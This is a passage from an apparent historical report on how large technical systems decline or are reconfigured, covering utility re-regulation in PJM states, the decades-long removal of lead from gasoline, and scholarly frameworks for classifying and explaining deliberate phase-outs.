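Utilities in restructured states have used the shortage to argue that they should own generation again, which would earn them a regulated return on every plant they built. The Energy and Policy Institute's *Utilities lobby for re-regulation across PJM* lists private meetings, advertising and draft laws that Exelon, FirstEnergy and PPL, three of the region's largest utility companies, have used to press their case. The institute, a watchdog that criticises utilities, also named Duquesne Light, which denied taking part.

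The results by late 2026 were mixed:

- In Maryland, a bill that Exelon's utilities supported failed in the 2026 session, according to Center for Progressive Reform's *The Devil in the Details* (2026). The center had campaigned against it.
- In New Jersey, a 2025 proposal would have let utilities own plants again and would have ended the right of their customers to choose another supplier, as Holland & Knight (2025) explained. In July 2026 the governor instead signed a law directing the state to seek bids for at least one new nuclear plant, which both chambers had passed unanimously, according to New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Gov. Sherrill Signs Bill Directing New Nuclear Power Construction* (2026).
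- In Pennsylvania, lawmakers introduced bills in both chambers. P3 (2026), a group of power producers, warned that one of them would move the risk of building plants from investors to customers.
- In New York, regulators were considering whether to let utilities build wind and solar farms, with no deadline for a decision, according to WSHU's *Banned from owning power plants, NY utilities now want to build* (2026). Con Edison, New York City's utility, was among the companies asking for the change.

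The main disagreement is over who pays when a project goes wrong. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, told WSHU that "when utilities build projects, they put the risk on the public". The overruns on the Vogtle reactors in Georgia are the obvious example. In a competitive market, though, a shortage raises the price customers pay for power from every existing plant. Regulation protects customers better from shortages but worse from bad investments, so the better choice depends on how much new demand arrives. If companies build fewer data centers than planners expect, customers of regulated utilities could spend decades paying for plants nobody needs, as they did after the 1970s.

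Borenstein and Bushnell's account fits the new campaign fairly well. They found that voters and politicians tend to favour whichever system is cheaper at the time, and that the regret of 2007 and 2008 faded once gas prices fell. But the utilities, which in the 1990s mostly tried to protect themselves from restructuring, are now leading the effort to undo it. Exelon, which owns Insull's old company Commonwealth Edison, spun off its power plants as Constellation Energy in 2022. In October 2026 it was pressing for a larger role in generation again (Patel, 2026, *Exelon Executive Sees Potential Return to Regulated Generation to Meet Soaring Demand*).

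## The removal of lead from gasoline, 1921 to 2021

Governments removed lead from gasoline, but oil companies kept their refineries and drivers kept their cars. Electricity restructuring, by contrast, changed who owned American power plants and left the equipment alone. About 90 percent of American gasoline still contained lead in 1976, and by 1996 leaded fuel was illegal for cars. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline at filling stations, stopped in July 2021.

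### Why refiners added lead

A gasoline engine squeezes a mixture of fuel and air and lights it with a spark. Squeezing harder gets more power from each gallon, but part of the hot mixture may then explode before the flame reaches it. This explosion, called knock, wastes power and can damage the engine. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knock.

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer working for General Motors, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound, to gasoline stopped engine knock. Inside the cylinder it breaks down into fine particles of lead oxide, which interrupt the chemical reactions that cause knock. The lead would soon have fouled the engine, so the makers added bromine and chlorine compounds that carried it out through the exhaust into the air.

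Ethanol also raises octane, but it had to make up roughly a tenth of the fuel, and anybody could distil it. Less than a teaspoon of tetraethyl lead treated a gallon, and General Motors held patents on its use. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) attributes the choice of lead to its low cost and to public ignorance of its dangers. But doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and workers making the additive began to die soon after it went on sale in 1923.

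### Kehoe's laboratory

In October 1924 five men died and dozens went to hospital after handling tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. Several cities and states banned leaded gasoline. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, suspended sales in May 1925 while a committee appointed by the surgeon general investigated.

The committee had about seven months. It compared 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer use might produce harm that its short study could not detect, and it asked for further research at public expense. The government did not follow this up, and the industry paid for most of the research over the next four decades.

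Much of that money went to Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, who ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Kehoe argued that people had always absorbed lead from food and water, that the body excreted it about as fast, and that nobody fell ill below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. He found lead in everyone he tested, including farmers in a Mexican village with hardly any cars, though they ate from lead-glazed dishes. He also held that critics had to prove harm before anyone restricted the product. Such proof was unlikely to appear, because his laboratory did most of the relevant work and its sponsors could review results before publication.

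### Patterson and the children's studies

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject in the 1950s while measuring lead in meteorites to calculate the age of the Earth. Lead from the surrounding air and dust kept getting into his samples, so he built an extremely clean laboratory, where he could measure traces of lead that other laboratories could not separate from their own contamination.

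Patterson then found far more lead near the ocean surface than in deep water, which meant most of it had arrived recently. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors. If he was right, Kehoe had mistaken a common level of lead for a natural one. In 1969 Patterson and two colleagues reported that lead in Greenland's snow had risen more than 200-fold since 800 BC, with the steepest rise after 1940. Smelting caused much of the earlier increase, but the rise after 1940 coincided with the spread of cars. The American Petroleum Institute stopped funding him, and the National Academy of Sciences left him off the panel that reviewed airborne lead for its 1972 report.

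Patterson had shown that the exposure was not natural, but not that it did harm. Evidence of harm came from children. City screening programmes found many with raised blood lead but no obvious symptoms. In 1979 Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, measured lead in the baby teeth of Massachusetts schoolchildren, and those with the most lead scored about four points lower on IQ tests after he adjusted for family background. Scientists who had worked for the lead industry accused him of misconduct in 1991. Investigators cleared him, and later studies in several countries found similar effects. Needleman's paper came too late to influence the first American rules, but it strengthened the case for tighter ones.

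### The catalytic converter

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in exhaust by 90 percent within a few years. Most chose the catalytic converter, a canister in which the exhaust passes over platinum and similar metals that turn these pollutants into carbon dioxide and water. Lead coats the metals and keeps the exhaust from reaching them, so a few tankfuls of leaded gasoline can ruin a converter.

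Carmakers now needed unleaded fuel. General Motors, which had created the market for lead, had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and no longer profited from the additive. In January 1973 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered all but the smallest filling stations to offer one unleaded grade by July 1974. New cars had narrow filler necks that only the unleaded nozzle fitted. Some drivers still put leaded fuel in them, because it was about 7 cents a gallon cheaper.

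### The health rules and the court

The EPA also proposed to reduce lead in the remaining leaded gasoline to protect health, but it delayed its decision until the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued and a court gave the agency 30 days to decide. The schedule in EPA (1973), published on 28 November, cut the average lead content across all gasoline to 1.7 grams per gallon in 1975 and 0.6 in 1978. The agency estimated the cost at no more than $75 million, or less than a tenth of a cent per gallon.

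Ethyl, three other makers of lead additives and a refiners' association challenged the rules. The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict an additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the companies argued that this required proof that lead from cars, by itself, had already hurt people. Two of three appeals judges sided with them in December 1974.

The full court reversed that decision five to four in March 1976. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) held that a significant risk of harm was enough to justify regulation, just as a hurricane can endanger a town that comes through unharmed. The judges also held that the EPA could consider lead from cars together with lead from food and paint, because lead from all three enters the blood. Car exhaust was the easiest source to control and accounted for about 90 percent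 of the lead in the air. The ruling removed the burden of proof that had protected the industry since the 1920s.

The EPA kept postponing the limits, and they did not take effect until October 1979. By then, five model years of cars with catalytic converters were on the road.

### Why the refiners changed sides

The industry tried to reverse the rules in 1978, 1982 and 1985, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF, 2011), which had campaigned against lead since 1970. Its best chance came in August 1981, when Ronald Reagan's White House put the rules under review. Small refiners could not afford the equipment to replace lead, and the additive makers said regulation was unnecessary because lead was disappearing anyway.

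The White House planned to relax the regulation of lead in gasoline, but in October 1982 the EPA made the rules stricter. According to Loeb, in *Leading the Charge*, many refiners who had opposed regulating lead since the 1920s came out against the plan. Newell and Rogers explain that several large refiners had already paid for equipment that made high-octane fuel without lead, so weaker rules would have helped their smaller competitors, who had exemptions. New health evidence from the Centers for Disease Control also made it awkward for the administration to relax the rules. Small refiners sued, but Judge Patricia Wald and two colleagues gave them only a little more time.

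The 1982 rules also closed a loophole by applying the limit to leaded gasoline only. The old limit of 0.5 grams per gallon was an average over all gasoline, so a refiner whose output was half unleaded could put 1 gram in each leaded gallon, and one whose output was four-fifths unleaded could put in 2.5 grams.

| Date | Limit for most American refiners |
|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5 grams per gallon, averaged over all gasoline |
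| November 1982 | 1.1 grams per leaded gallon |
| July 1985 | 0.5 grams per leaded gallon |
| January 1986 | 0.1 grams per leaded gallon |
| January 1996 | No lead in gasoline for road vehicles |

### Trading lead credits

The EPA let refiners trade lead credits to make its 1982 limit of 1.1 grams per gallon easier on small refiners. Suppose a large refiner makes 100 million gallons of leaded gasoline in a quarter at 0.9 grams per gallon. It uses 20 million grams less than the limit allows and can sell credits for that amount. A small refiner with older equipment makes 50 million gallons at 1.5 grams per gallon, which puts it 20 million grams over its limit, so it buys those credits. At a cent a gram, it pays $200,000, or 0.4 cents a gallon. Total lead use is the same as if both had met the limit.

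Lead credits usually cost less than a cent a gram at first, and 2 to 5 cents after the EPA announced deeper cuts. In 1985 refiners could also bank credits. They banked 10.6 billion grams, which eased the drop to 0.1 grams per gallon in 1986 and 1987. By the second quarter of 1987, more than half of all lead rights were being traded. Newell and Rogers estimate that banking alone saved the industry over $225 million. They put the total saving from trading in the hundreds of millions, but that figure is less certain because nobody recorded prices systematically.

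Trading also attracted unexpected participants, including filling stations. A station that mixed 100,000 gallons of alcohol into leaded gasoline counted as having produced 100,000 more gallons of it. Each added gallon came with an allowance of 1.1 grams of lead but contained none, so the station could sell 110,000 grams of credits. About 300 of these blenders were reporting trades by the start of 1985, and about 600 a year later. Their reports contained many errors, and some refiners claimed credits for gasoline they had never made. The EPA proposed $54 million in penalties in 1987 alone. Trading ended that December, and from 1988 every refinery had to meet the limit of 0.1 grams per gallon itself.

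### Lead in fuel and lead in blood

National health surveys found that Americans' average blood lead fell from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, or 37 percent, between 1976 and 1980, as the amount of lead used in gasoline fell by about half. Joseph Annest and colleagues published these blood figures in 1983. *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline Evidence*, the Cry Wolf Project's catalogue of research on the dispute, attributes the fall to the EPA's health regulation. But the limits on refiners had barely begun in early 1980, so most of the early decline must have come from drivers replacing old cars with new ones that needed unleaded fuel.

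By 1990 refiners were using 99.8 percent less lead in gasoline than in 1976, and average blood lead was 2.8 micrograms per deciliter in surveys from 1988 to 1991. Manufacturers had also stopped using lead solder in most food cans over the same period, which contributed to the decline in blood lead. Gasoline was probably the larger cause, since blood lead had risen in summer, when people drove more, and fallen in winter, when they drove less.

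Newell and Rogers cite an estimate that the limits on refiners produced about 36 percent of the fall in gasoline lead between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. New cars accounted for the rest. The health rules brought the end of leaded gasoline forward by several years. Wilson (1985), in *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action*, reports that the agency expected the final cut to spare 172,000 children from harm in 1986 alone.

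When EPA (1985) announced that cut, it had weighed the costs and benefits in detail. The table gives its estimates for 1986.

| Effect | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Less high blood pressure, heart disease and stroke in men aged 40 to 59 | 5,897 |
| Lower car maintenance and fuel bills | 1,101 |
| Less medical care and special schooling for children | 600 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
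| Higher refining costs | −608 |

The blood-pressure estimate was the newest and most disputed part of the benefits. Without it, the benefits were still about three times the cost, and drivers' savings on maintenance alone exceeded the refiners' costs. The estimate of benefits to children was low because it counted only the costs of treatment and schooling, not the later costs of a lower IQ.

The EPA also calculated that a complete ban in 1988 would be worth its cost, but waited because it feared damage to old engines. In 1990, Congress set the date for the ban. Hardly any leaded gasoline remained by 1996, when the agency's administrator, Carol Browner, signed the final rule. Galst and Glavinskas recall that she called the phase-out "one of the great environmental achievements of all time".

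### The worldwide campaign

In 2002 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) helped launch a partnership of governments, oil and car companies, and campaign groups to end the use of leaded gasoline everywhere. It was then still used in 117 countries, according to Smithsonian Magazine (2021). Many governments had already decided to stop using it but did not know how. EPA's *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline* lists their doubts about substitutes, costs, refineries and old cars.

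The partnership answered these doubts with workshops, technical advice for refineries, blood tests and publicity. Countries that imported their fuel could order a different grade, and sub-Saharan Africa had stopped selling leaded gasoline by early 2006. Countries with old state refineries took longer. In 2016, after Afghanistan, Myanmar and North Korea had stopped, only Algeria, Iraq and Yemen still sold leaded gasoline.

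Innospec, the remaining producer of tetraethyl lead, worked against the campaign. The American company, which had a plant in north-west England, pleaded guilty in 2010 to paying bribes to sell the additive in Iraq and Indonesia, and agreed to pay $40 million to American and British authorities. Its agents had bribed Indonesian officials to keep buying lead while the country was planning to stop using it. In Iraq, the company paid to make a rival additive fail a field test. A London court jailed three former executives in 2014.

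Innospec's *Form 10-K* (2026) no longer lists lead additives for car fuel among the company's products. Innospec had stopped making and selling them by July 2020, a year before Algeria used up its last stocks. The campaign had taken away nearly all of Innospec's customers by then, but the end of supply left Algeria little choice about when to stop. AVweb's *Innospec Wants To Discontinue Producing Tetraethyl Lead (TEL) By 2030* states that some regions still put the additive in car fuel, so the phase-out may not be quite complete despite its official end.

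DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) reported a UN estimate that the phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year and reduces crime. Tsai and Hatfield, who published the calculation in 2011, extrapolated from a few well-studied countries to the rest of the world, so the figure is only a rough estimate. The effect on crime is much less certain than the effect on children's IQ.

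### Aviation fuel and soil

Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded gasoline. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) reports about 175,000 active aircraft, which used around 180 million gallons in 2023. The fuel contains at most about 2.1 grams of lead per gallon, so these aircraft release up to 380 metric tons of lead a year. American cars burned well over 200,000 tons in 1973.

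Congress wants leaded aviation fuel gone by the end of 2030, and by 2032 in Alaska. The FAA has concluded that no unleaded fuel can both meet the specification written for the leaded one and suit every engine, and some aircraft may need modifications. Three companies have developed candidates but do not currently support mixing them with one another, and the FAA has put off a full schedule until after late 2027 (Ryan 2026, *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others*). Pilots have kept buying leaded fuel even where an unleaded one is available. One San Diego airport sold over a million gallons of leaded fuel in two years while also offering an unleaded one (Walsh 2026, *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales*).

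Small planes kept using leaded fuel because no new engine part required unleaded fuel, as the catalytic converter had in cars, and because owners keep their planes for decades, so the fleet is replaced very slowly. Leaded aviation fuel may end because its lead additive, tetraethyllead, is no longer made. *Background document for tetraethyllead*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a single British plant as the world's only known source, and Innospec plans to stop production by 2030.

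Lead from gasoline will remain in the ground long after the phase-out because it does not decay. American cars released several million tons of it, and much of this settled in city soil and beside busy roads, where dry weather turns it back into dust that children swallow. Old paint and smelters added more. In 2024 the EPA halved the level of lead in residential soil that prompts further investigation, from 400 parts per million to 200. Half of American children tested between 2018 and 2020 had detectable lead in their blood, according to the Environmental Defense Fund, though at far lower levels than in the 1970s.

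### Why lead was easier to remove than cars

Drivers gave up very little in the switch to unleaded gasoline. They used the same roads and filling stations, and the EPA estimated that the real difference in cost between leaded and unleaded fuel was under 2 cents a gallon. Giving up cars, by contrast, would have meant changing where people lived and worked, which is why Feenberg thought Americans could not easily go back to the trolley.

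Refiners could replace lead using processes they already understood. Isomerization, which rearranges the molecules in gasoline, supplied about 40 percent of the octane lost in the final cut in lead. Other additives, chiefly MTBE, supplied a third, and more intensive refining made up most of the rest. MTBE later leaked into groundwater, and by 2006 most American refiners had replaced it with ethanol, which their predecessors had passed over in the 1920s.

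Removing lead also hurt few companies. A handful made the additives, while carmakers needed the lead gone and large refiners could profit from its removal. Nobody has assembled such a coalition against the car or oil. *As World Celebrates End of Leaded Petrol* (Cullinan, 2021) reports UNEP's hope that the campaign holds lessons for phasing out fossil fuels. The campaign's methods may transfer, but replacing gasoline also means replacing engines, filling stations and much of the refinery.

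Removing lead even helped the car survive. Catalytic converters worked only with unleaded fuel, and they removed most of the carbon monoxide and unburned fuel that had turned voters against car exhaust in the 1960s. Americans drove almost twice as many miles in 1990 as in 1970.

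## Which systems were dismantled and which were rearranged

Leaded gasoline disappeared from filling stations, but cars carried on without it. Whether a mature system ended there depends on whether one counts the additive or the car. The other cases raise similar doubts, and four questions help to sort them:

- Did the service shrink, measured in rides, calls or kilowatt-hours?
- Did anyone remove the equipment?
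- Did control pass to other owners or regulators?
- Did another system take over the function?

The table gives the answers and the resulting verdict for each system.

| System | Service shrank? | Equipment went? | Control changed hands? | Function moved? | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American streetcars | Yes, to a handful of cities | Yes, almost 17,000 miles of track | Often, to bus companies and public agencies | Yes, to buses and cars | Dismantled: little of the network survived |
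| German nuclear power | Yes, to nothing in 2023 | Reactors shut for good | No | Yes, to other power sources | Dismantled: the law set closing dates |
| Lead in car fuel | Yes, to almost nothing by 2021 | The additive went, the refineries stayed | No | Yes, to other ways of raising octane | Phased out: refiners replaced one ingredient |
| American nuclear power | No, output rose | Mostly not | Partly, to independent owners | No | Stagnated: orders stopped, but reactors ran more |
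| Bell System | No | No | Yes, to seven regional companies | No | Reconfigured: the same network had new owners |
| Electricity monopolies | No | No | Yes, in some states | No | Reconfigured: generation opened to competition |
| IBM and Microsoft | No | No | No | Partly, to smaller computers and phones | Neither: both companies changed some conduct and stayed whole |

The answer to all four questions is yes only for the streetcars. Sovacool and colleagues also class the streetcars as a decline and American telephones as a reconfiguration. They think fully established systems rarely decline completely, which is a reasonable impression, but they based it on selected examples and did not measure how often complete decline occurs.

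The questions compare a system with its own past, so they don't count growth that never happened. American nuclear power therefore counts as merely stagnant, even though utilities ordered and then cancelled many reactors. The outcome was much worse than stagnation for the manufacturers that had expected to build them.

### Catastrophic change or no change at all

The verdict on electricity is the easiest to dispute. Hirsh and Serchuk (1996) ask in the subtitle of *Momentum shifts in the American electric utility system* whether the industry had gone through catastrophic change "or no change at all". The article came out in April 1996, two years before California opened its market.

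A historian could reasonably have described the electric power system as unchanged or as greatly changed, depending on whether they studied its equipment or its managers. Customers were using more power each year and receiving it over the same wires, but independent producers and stricter regulators had weakened the managers' control over the building of power plants.

In his 2013 essay, Hirsh argues that the managers had lost much of their influence and that the old consensus was still breaking down. Much of that influence went to bodies that owned no power plants. By the end of 2006, 21 states and Washington, DC, required power companies to get a set amount of electricity from renewable sources. Sixteen states had created funds, paid for by a charge on power bills, to promote efficiency or clean energy. One of these programmes, Efficiency Vermont, took over demand reduction from almost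 all of the state's utilities. It reported saving 140,000 megawatt-hours in 2008 at about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, when utility power cost 14 cents.

Some of his other evidence is weaker. American businesses and households owned about 12 million small generators by 2007, with a combined capacity of around 200 gigawatts, twice that of the country's nuclear reactors. But most were backup units that seldom ran, so their owners still depended on the utilities. Hirsh also accepts that executives regained some influence in the states that restored regulation. Control spread among several groups, and no single new group replaced the managers. "Catastrophic" is too strong for that change, though only the wires and the customers stayed the same.

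### Summerton's types of reconfiguration

Jane Summerton, who edited a 1994 book on how large technical systems change, divided reconfiguration into three types, which Sovacool and colleagues summarise.

Geographic reconfiguration joins similar systems across a border and makes them work to common standards. The regional grid operator PJM did this for utilities in several states.

Functional reconfiguration combines complementary parts of different systems, as when railways adopted the telegraph and electric power. American electric utilities did something similar when they bought streetcar lines.

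Organisational reconfiguration makes the limits of a monopoly less clear without changing the system's territory or function. This happened to the telephone network when customers could attach other companies' equipment and MCI could send its calls over Bell's local lines.

Summerton's types all describe systems that link up, and she argues that the participants gain from linking without giving up their autonomy. This fits PJM, whose members could trade power and still own their networks, but not the events of 1984, when a court decree separated the local companies from AT&T. Congress also broke a functional link in 1935, when it pushed utilities to sell their transit lines. Sovacool and colleagues call such separations delinking. Their example is the Cold War, which cut transport, energy and communication links through the middle of Europe. Bell and the restructured utilities went through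 both linking and delinking, because the authorities split the companies and also made them connect with rivals.

The removal of lead fits none of Summerton's types, because nobody joined or separated any systems. It is closer to what Geels and Schot (2007) call transformation in *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways*, where outsiders criticise an established industry, which adjusts its rules and practices but survives. Here the outsiders were Patterson, Needleman and the environmental groups, and the industry that adjusted was the refiners.

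### Streetcars or urban transport

All of these verdicts depend on how the system is defined. The streetcar system ended, but urban transport as a whole adjusted and grew, since buses and private cars more than made up for the streetcars' losses in the 1920s.

Whether a system was dismantled or rearranged can depend on how much of it a researcher studies, which scholars call the unit-of-analysis problem. Berkhout, Smith and Stirling raised it in *Socio-technological regimes and transition contexts* (2004) as a criticism of research on large technical changes, using electricity as their example. When gas replaces coal, one system gives way to another at the level of fuel, but only an input changes in the whole chain from power station to customer.

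Someone who believes that mature systems are irreversible can explain away any counterexample by defining the system more broadly. They can say that the real system behind the torn-up streetcar tracks was urban transport, and that the one behind Germany's closed reactors was electricity supply. No event could count against a belief defended this way, because people will always travel and use energy in some form. Someone who thinks that any system can be undone can do the reverse and define the system as a single streetcar line, because single lines close all the time.

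Geels and Schot reply that researchers must choose a level before applying the theory and then stay at it. They accept that systems nest inside one another. Transport divides into air, land and water, land transport into trains, trams, buses, cars and bicycles, and each of those into local and longer journeys. A researcher may choose any of these levels. Geels and Schot consider a change that affects only one industry too small to count as a system change, because a system includes suppliers, users and regulators as well as competing firms.

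### Fixing the measure as well

Fixing the unit is not enough if the researcher can still choose the measure afterwards. Sovacool (2016) used ten examples of fast transitions to argue that energy transitions need not take long. In *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, Grübler, Wilson and Nemet (2016) objected that he had counted a transition as complete when the new technology reached a quarter of the market, while the slower historical cases he compared them with used half. They calculated that this difference alone halved the length of his transitions.

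Flows, such as the cars sold in a year, can change much faster than stocks, such as all the cars on the road. By 2009 about 90 percent of new cars sold in Brazil could run on either gasoline or ethanol, but in 2010 such cars were only 40 percent of registered cars, and ethanol supplied 18 percent of the energy used on the roads. In the United States, practically all new cars had catalytic converters within a year of the rules taking effect, but it took 10 years for converters to reach 80 percent of the cars on the road and 20 years to reach 98 percent. Leaded-fuel cars therefore nearly disappeared from new sales in the mid-1970s but from the roads only in the mid-1990s.

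Whether a system counts as dismantled can also depend on the share of its length it must lose. American canals had lost more than half of their peak length by about 1900, and American railways had lost about 40 percent of theirs by 1986. Both were dismantled if the cut-off is a third, only the canals were if it is half, and neither was if it is 90 percent.

Fixing the unit and the measure in advance prevents this kind of adjustment, but it does not show which unit is right. The literature gives little guidance. *High Variability Discourse*, an essay on research into large technical systems, finds that works on the subject make "enormously varied" conceptual claims. Hughes's own theory is a better guide because it concerns systems whose parts work together on a task. Streetcar companies coordinated their tracks, cars, crews and power supply. Nobody coordinated the urban transport of 1925,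 in which streetcar companies, bus operators and motorists competed for the same streets. The streetcar system is therefore the fairer unit for testing momentum, and its removal is a counterexample to the claim that mature systems cannot end.

Historians cannot set the unit, measure and cut-off for these cases in advance, because they already know the outcomes. They can do so for a system whose fate is still open, such as leaded aviation fuel. Today they could define the unit as leaded fuel for American piston aircraft, the measure as gallons burned in a year, and the cut-off as 10 percent of the 180 million gallons used in 2023. If the aircraft burned more than 18 million gallons in 2035, the phase-out would have failed by that date, and nobody could claim otherwise by switching the unit to aviation in general.

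### Which verdicts change

Widening the unit changes some verdicts much more than others.

| Event | Verdict on the narrower system | Verdict on the wider system |
|---|---|---|
| Cities closed streetcar lines | Streetcars: dismantled | Urban transport: grew |
| Germany closed its reactors | Nuclear power: dismantled | Electricity supply: changed its sources |
| Governments banned leaded gasoline | Lead additives: phased out | Cars: kept growing |
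| American utilities stopped ordering reactors | Reactor construction: almost ended for decades | Nuclear power: stagnated, with higher output |
| A decree split AT&T | Bell as one company: ended | Telephone network: reconfigured |

The lead additive in petrol is the hardest case to classify, because it was only one component of the car system. Its removal shows that a government can take a harmful part out of a system with great momentum, but it is weak evidence that a government could remove the whole system.

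Bell's classification as rearranged depends little on how the system is defined. Whether the system is the telephone network or all of telecommunications, service continued after 1984 under different control. The system ended in 1984 only if it is defined as the company itself.

IBM still dominated mainframes after the lawsuit, but rivals had eroded much of its dominance of the wider data-processing industry while the case was in court. The change therefore looks larger across the whole industry than in mainframes alone.

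Whether a technology appears to be growing or declining also depends on the country studied. Grübler and colleagues point out that nuclear power was at an early stage of growth in China, held a stable share of the market in the United States and was losing share in Germany.

### Reversals that lasted and reversals later undone

Some of these changes proved permanent, and others lasted only a few years. In *Technologies in Decline*, a collection of studies on how technologies end, Koretsky, Stegmaier and colleagues (2023) warn that decline does not follow a straight line and can be reversed. They use the term "zombie technology" for a technology that powerful interests try to revive, and give coal power as an example.

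Some changes have lasted. American car fuel has been free of lead since 1996. Telephone customers have kept the right to attach their own equipment, even though the companies merged again. Most American cities that closed their streetcars have never rebuilt them. Some lasting changes were incomplete. Koretsky defines decline as a fall in production or use to a niche or to nothing. That definition covers leaded fuel, which remained in use in small planes, and the pesticide DDT, which health authorities kept for controlling insects that spread disease.

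Legislators and companies undid several other changes:

- California ended customers' right to choose an electricity supplier less than four years after the market opened. Virginia also went back to regulation, in 2007, but its power prices then rose sharply anyway.
- Congress replaced the Bell decree in 1996, and mergers then reunited much of the old company.
- The Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan closed in 2022 and regained its operating status in 2025.

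In all three the wires, switches or reactor were still there, so the reversal needed legal approval and some repairs but no new network.

French trams came back after most cities had removed theirs, so the return took far longer and cost far more than it would have with the old lines still in place. Passalacqua notes that French planners promoted the projects partly as the tram's return. The service did return, but the cities had to build new track, vehicles and reserved lanes. Judged by equipment, the first tram system was dismantled and a second one replaced it.

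Germany's nuclear phase-out is too recent to classify, since the last reactors closed only in April 2023. Koretsky and colleagues point out that nuclear waste outlives the plants that produced it and needs its own facilities and staff. Part of the nuclear system will therefore have to keep operating even if no German reactor runs again.

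## The forces that ended momentum, compared across the cases

Telegram customers switched to the telephone, a court decree broke up Bell, and weak demand and rising costs ended reactor orders. A general theory of decline would have to cover all of these. Researchers began serious work on such a theory only about 15 years ago. Most of them study climate policy, so their theories draw mainly on coal, nuclear power, light bulbs and cars.

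### How researchers came to explain decline

*Regime destabilisation as the flipside of energy transitions* (Turnheim and Geels, 2012) follows the British coal industry from 1913 to 1997 and describes its decline as at once technical, economic, political and cultural. *The destabilisation of existing regimes* (Turnheim and Geels, 2013) explains how these aspects interact. Outside pressures build up, the industry responds, and its members gradually lose their commitment to the old ways of working. That commitment is close to what Hughes meant by momentum.

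Companies can also weaken themselves. Kungl and Geels (2016) suggest that Germany's large electricity companies fell partly because they underestimated renewable energy, paid too much for foreign rivals in the mid-2000s and decided to build many new coal plants.

The last stage of decline can be fast. Isoaho and Markard (2020) found that British coal collapsed within a few years once the industry stopped resisting. They attribute this to the spread of wind power, pressure from government policies and the industry's failed promises of "clean coal". Turnheim, in a chapter of Koretsky and Stegmaier's collection, warns that a rapid final collapse makes the whole decline look faster than it was, because decades of slower weakening usually come first.

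These studies mostly treat decline as something that happens to an industry. Stegmaier, Kuhlmann and Visser (2014), in *The discontinuation of socio-technical systems as a governance problem*, asked how governments end a technology on purpose. They studied the European Union's ban on incandescent light bulbs, which began with 100-watt bulbs in 2009 and was extended in steps to weaker ones until September 2012. The manufacturers' federation had considered proposing a phase-out before any regulation existed. Opponents warned that the replacement lamps could harm people's health, but a scientific committee found most of these fears groundless. Citizens organised against the ban only after the decision, with petitions and a film called *Bulb Fiction*.

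Stegmaier and his co-authors call the light bulb an exception because so few people resisted. They also point out that ending a technology creates new work for governments, which they call aftercare. For bulbs, this included exemptions for medical lamps and plans to withdraw one of the replacements, the compact fluorescent lamp, because it contains mercury.

By 2020 deliberate decline had become a field of its own. Rosenbloom and Rinscheid (2020), in *Deliberate decline*, argued that innovation alone would not displace systems that depend on fossil fuels. Rinscheid, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2021), in *From terminating to transforming*, warned about phase-outs that stand alone. They cited Sweden's nuclear phase-out, which the country later reversed, and the bans on the pesticide DDT, after which the production and use of other pesticides grew. They think phase-outs work best alongside policies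 that support a replacement, but their short article does not test this claim.

### Four processes of decline

The most systematic account so far is from 2025. Bento, Nuñez-Jimenez and Kittner, in *Decline processes in technological innovation systems*, started from a standard list of processes that help a new technology grow, and reversed four of them:

- Loss of legitimacy. People come to see the technology as harmful or outdated, and the law turns against it.
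- Expectations of exit. Firms and investors stop believing in its future and look elsewhere.
- A shrinking market, as buyers switch to a rival, stop needing the product or meet a ban.
- Withdrawal of resources. Money, skilled staff and suppliers become harder to find.

The three researchers chose four energy technologies after consulting experts. They searched a database for articles on the decline of these technologies and narrowed the 1,094 results to 66. They then sorted the events in those articles under the four processes and traced how one process affected another.

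| Technology | Main region | Leading process | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent bulbs | Europe | Shrinking market | Efficiency standards ended most sales, and General Electric left the business |
| Oil heating | United States | Withdrawal of resources | Loans for new oil boilers dried up, and cheap gas later took more customers |
| Nuclear power | Europe | Loss of legitimacy | Opposition grew in the 1970s and revived after accidents in 1979, 1986 and 2011 |
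| Combustion cars | Europe | Expectations of exit | Governments set end dates for sales, and carmakers moved investment to electric cars |

All four processes appeared in all four cases. Loss of legitimacy came early, and the shrinking market mattered most in the later stages. The processes also reinforced one another. For example, falling bulb sales drove manufacturers away, which reduced sales further. But decline was not steady. The first Trump administration suspended the American bulb ban, and the next administration restored it. Volvo promised in 2019 to sell only electric cars by 2030, then withdrew the promise in 2024.

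It is not very surprising that all four processes were present in every case, because they come close to describing what decline is. A technology that is disappearing must have a shrinking market, for example. The order in which the processes appear is also uncertain, since it was partly inferred by comparing cars, which are in early decline, with bulbs, which are in late decline.

The order does not fit American nuclear power well. Utilities there cancelled reactors mostly because of weak demand and trouble raising money, rarely because a state refused permission. Loss of legitimacy explains the German phase-out much better.

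### Decline policies under the Paris Agreement

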